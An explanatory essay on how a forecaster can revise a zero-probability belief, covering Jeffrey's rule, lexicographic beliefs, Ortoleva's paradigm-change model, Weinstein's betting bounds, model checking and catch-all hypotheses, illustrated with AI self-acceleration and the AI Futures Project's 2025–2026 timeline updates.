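The best-known alternative to ordinary conditioning doesn't help. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that a person is unsure of. Suppose an observer vaguely remembers hearing that the panel reported "shorter", and gives this a probability q of 90%. Jeffrey's rule averages the posteriors that the observer would have reached if certain:

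new P(H) = q × P(H | shorter) + (1 − q) × P(H | longer)

An observer who started at 20% would go to 50% after "shorter" and to about 6% after "longer", and the new probability is a weighted average of the two, 46%. For an observer who started at zero, both posteriors are zero, so any average of them is also zero.

This person can't use Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of self-acceleration directly to, say, 10%. The rule requires the person's old probabilities conditional on self-acceleration, and calculating those means dividing zero by zero.

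### Fallback beliefs

Karl Popper avoided dividing by zero by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from unconditional ones. With a Popper function, a person can have a definite probability for A given B even if B has probability zero. In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel described a similar idea called lexicographic beliefs, in which a person holds a ranked list of probability assignments and ordinarily uses the first. If something happens that the first rules out, the person moves down the list to an assignment that allowed it and conditions that assignment on the event.

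A dogmatic observer could rank D, the forecast without self-acceleration, above E, the forecast with it. In the earlier example with bounded errors, Bayes' rule gave no posterior after a report that D ruled out. An observer with this ranking moves to E after such a report and agrees with the open observer from then on.

The list is useless when errors follow a bell curve, because every finite record then has a positive probability under D and the observer never reaches E. The list also leads to strange bets. The observer would accept a free ticket that pays a million dollars if E is right, but wouldn't pay a penny for it.

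### Abandoning a model that predicts badly

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) lets an observer drop a prior after news that the prior made improbable but not impossible. The observer assigns weights to several priors but uses only the one with the greatest weight. If that prior gave the news a probability above some threshold, the observer conditions it on the news as usual. Otherwise the observer updates the weights by Bayes' rule, picks the prior that now has the greatest weight, and conditions that prior on the news.

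Suppose D has a weight of 90%, E has 10%, and the threshold is 5%. At first the observer uses D alone, and so bets as if self-acceleration were impossible. One report of "shorter" has a probability of 20% under D, so the observer keeps D. Two in a row have a probability of only 4%, which is below the threshold, so the observer recalculates the weights. D's new weight is proportional to 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and E's to 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064. E now has 64% of the total, so the observer adopts it.

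A Bayesian who started at 10% would also be at 64% after two such reports, and would give the next one a 58% chance of being "shorter". Ortoleva's observer gives it an 80% chance, because he has switched from being certain that self-acceleration is false to being certain that it is true.

The procedure seems to use the news twice, first to choose the new prior and then to update it. That alone is not a fault, since a Bayesian with several hypotheses also uses each observation both to reweight them and to revise the forecasts that each one makes. The fault is that the procedure discards the other 36%. An earlier version, Ortoleva's (2010) *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, suggests that people might do this anyway because considering many models takes effort and because complicated theories can fit past data too closely and predict worse.

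A more serious problem, which Weinstein (2012) raises in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, is that Ortoleva's axioms allow a threshold arbitrarily close to one and leave enough freedom in the weights to fit nearly any reaction to news. A low threshold does not solve this either, because every long record is improbable. Even the most likely record under D, fourteen reports of "longer", has a probability of only 4.4%. This does no harm in the example, because the weights would still favour D and the observer would pick it again.

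The model also works only if E is already on the observer's list. The observer in the example bet as if their prior were zero but kept a weight of 10% in reserve.

### What switching costs a bettor

The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1970s that an observer who plans to depart from Bayes' rule can lose money whatever happens. This could happen to the observer who will switch from D to E after two opening reports of "shorter", if a bookmaker knows about the plan.

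Before the first report, the observer sells the bookmaker, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if the first three reports are all "shorter". The bookmaker sells the observer, for $3.20, a ticket that pays $80 if the first two are. Both prices are fair under D. If the first two reports are "shorter", the observer collects $80 on the second ticket and spends it buying back the first, whose fair price under E is now $80. If either of those reports is "longer", both tickets are worthless. Either way, the observer has lost $2.40.

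Weinstein proves that such losses are small if switches are rare. The sure loss can't exceed the observer's initial probability of ever switching, multiplied by the most the observer could lose on bets made after a switch. Here that is 4% of $80, or $3.20.

The 5% has to cover every test the observer will ever run. Weinstein has the observer decide in advance which future records would trigger a switch, and keep a running total of their probabilities. An observer could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the next and so on, and continue testing forever without exceeding 5%.

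An observer with such a plan is less dogmatic than you would think from the initial prior. Weinstein shows that some Bayesian would accept and refuse the same bets, except for bets that are made before a switch and depend on what happens after it. For the observer in the example, this Bayesian gives each report a 20% chance of being "shorter", but if the first two are both "shorter", gives each later report an 80% chance. This Bayesian's prior that the panel will mostly report "shorter" in the long run is therefore 4%.

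### Checking a model against the data

Statisticians often reject models without a replacement in mind. George Box argued in 1980 that they need Bayes' rule to estimate quantities within a model, but that to criticize the model itself they need to separately compare its predictions with the data. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended this practice in 2013. They argued that good Bayesian statisticians rarely believe any of their models is true. Such statisticians fit a model, simulate data from it, and rebuild it if the simulated data look unlike the real data.

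The complaint about using data twice is stronger here. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger showed in 2000 that this check is too lenient, because a model just fitted to a record tends to resemble that record. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence for the model, though failing it is still informative.

In the artificial stream, a panel measures AI capability every month with an error of half a doubling (one noise unit). A sceptic assigns self-acceleration a prior probability of zero and expects capability to double every four months. If self-acceleration is true, the expected gap between the measurements and this forecast is 2.3 noise units at month 18, 3.2 at month 20 and 5.4 at month 24.

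Under the sceptic's model, a reading at least 2.3 units too high has a probability of about 1%, but the chance of at least one such reading in eighteen monthly checks is 16%. So at month 18 the sceptic can reasonably keep the model and write down what would refute it.

By month 20, a reading as high as the latest one has a probability of about one in 1,300 under the sceptic's model, and still below 2% after allowing for twenty checks. A sceptic who planned sixty monthly checks at the start, with a 5% chance of a false alarm among them, would reject the model after any reading more than 3.1 units too high. If self-acceleration is true, this plan has an 81% chance of rejecting the model by month 20 and a 99% chance by month 22. A sceptic with a zero prior who follows this plan thus gives up the four-month doubling time about as soon as a Bayesian who starts at one in a million reaches even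 odds.

The Bayesian, though, moves towards self-acceleration, while the sceptic can switch to another model without it. The obvious choice at month 20 is a faster exponential, which doubles every 3.3 months. The table gives the expected misfit, in standard deviations, for this and other models without self-acceleration. The check on the refitted exponential is a test for curvature in the whole record.

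| Model | Month 18 | Month 20 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Exponential with a refitted rate | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| One-off rise in pace, with refitted date and rates | about 1 or less | about 1 or less | about 1 |

At month 24 the faster exponential fails too. The sceptic can now adopt a model with a one-off rise, which passes every check and keeps the probability of self-acceleration at zero. When that model also fails, the sceptic can add a second rise, and so on, because a line with enough breaks can follow any curve.

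So model checking can lead a sceptic to reject one model after another without ever considering self-acceleration. The pattern of failures should embarrass the sceptic, because each repair comes after the fact and predicts that the pace will stay constant from then on, which it doesn't.

### Making room for new hypotheses

The sceptic could instead give self-acceleration a positive weight at month 24 and go back to conditioning. The question is how much weight.

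Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 that Bayesians reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something they haven't yet formulated. A new hypothesis gets its probability from the catch-all, and the old ones keep their relative odds. Suppose a forecaster has thought only of exponential curves, and gives them 99% and the catch-all 1%. On hearing of self-acceleration, the forecaster might assign it a tenth of the catch-all's probability, or 0.1%. Self-acceleration then needs ten bits of evidence to become as probable as the exponentials, and that evidence can include data from before the forecaster had heard of it.

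The catch-all makes no forecasts, so nobody can calculate how well it predicted the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent it by a set of probability assignments, which leaves some of the observer's probabilities indeterminate. The reserve also does not cover someone who has considered self-acceleration and assigned it zero probability, since for that person the hypothesis is not new.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, from axioms about how people choose when they discover new possibilities. If a forecaster gives 75% to a four-month doubling time and 25% to six months, and then adds self-acceleration at 10%, the other probabilities fall to 67.5% and 22.5%. The rule preserves their three-to-one ratio but doesn't determine the 10%. In an experiment by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, people did not systematically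 deviate from the rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one, but the results differed when a regime change was possible. A forecaster could well see self-acceleration as a regime change.

A new hypothesis can also get undeserved credit for fitting the data that inspired it. Anyone with 24 months of measurements can design a curve that passes close to all of them. A cautious remedy is to assign weights now and count only later observations. Suppose that at month 24 the former dogmatist gives 1% to self-acceleration and the other 99% to a one-off rise at month 11 with doublings every 2.3 months since. If self-acceleration is true, the next four months supply about nine bits of evidence, more than enough for even odds. This caution is unnecessary if someone published the hypothesis and its forecasts before the record began.

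### How one group rebuilt its model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published a series of such revisions. Its forecasters take self-acceleration seriously, but their earlier model ruled out a source of slowdown without their noticing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced a rebuilt model that December, explains that the old one implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it goes on, which means that β is zero in the growth equation. Conditioning on benchmark results could not have corrected this assumption, because every run of that part of the model shared it.

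The forecasters say that rebuilding the model changed their views more than new data did. With the median parameters of one of them, Eli Lifland, the predicted arrival of AI that can outperform a company's best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting AI to help less before that point, partly because of diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from new parameter estimates, and slower progress than expected on time horizons explains only 0.6 of that year.

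Rebuilding the model also changed their view of self-acceleration. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its contribution to the pace of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new one, if computing power is fixed and only AI's research judgement improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, but doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wrote that disputes about how to model this phase mattered more for the time being than evidence about the parameters.

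The project also checks its predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

New data mattered more in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had estimated. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

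In August the forecasters rebuilt the model again, and this time their forecasts barely moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to forecasting from time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

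In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Under Ortoleva's rule with a 5% threshold, they would have discarded the model.

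Instead, they conditioned the model on the speed-up of 1.7, keeping only the simulated futures that matched it. In those futures, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete is February 2027. They also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They then tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They all now expect such an AI in 2027.

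The forecasters could condition on METR's figure because the model had given it a small positive probability. But the simulations that match the figure come from the model's tail, and if the model is wrong, they may match for the wrong reasons. The forecast also depends on what the simulations have to match. When the forecasters added a second requirement, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

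Commentators disagreed about whether the forecasters had moved too slowly before or were moving too fast now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

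In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's report doesn't rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments, as opposed to training. According to a model he borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question about what they would give up imply a factor of only about 1.3.

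Like the sceptic at month 20, Tadepalli proposes a different model in which AI's feedback is weaker. Tadepalli's model has the advantage that it can be checked, because it predicts that Anthropic's records will show the company's computing power for experiments has grown well above trend.
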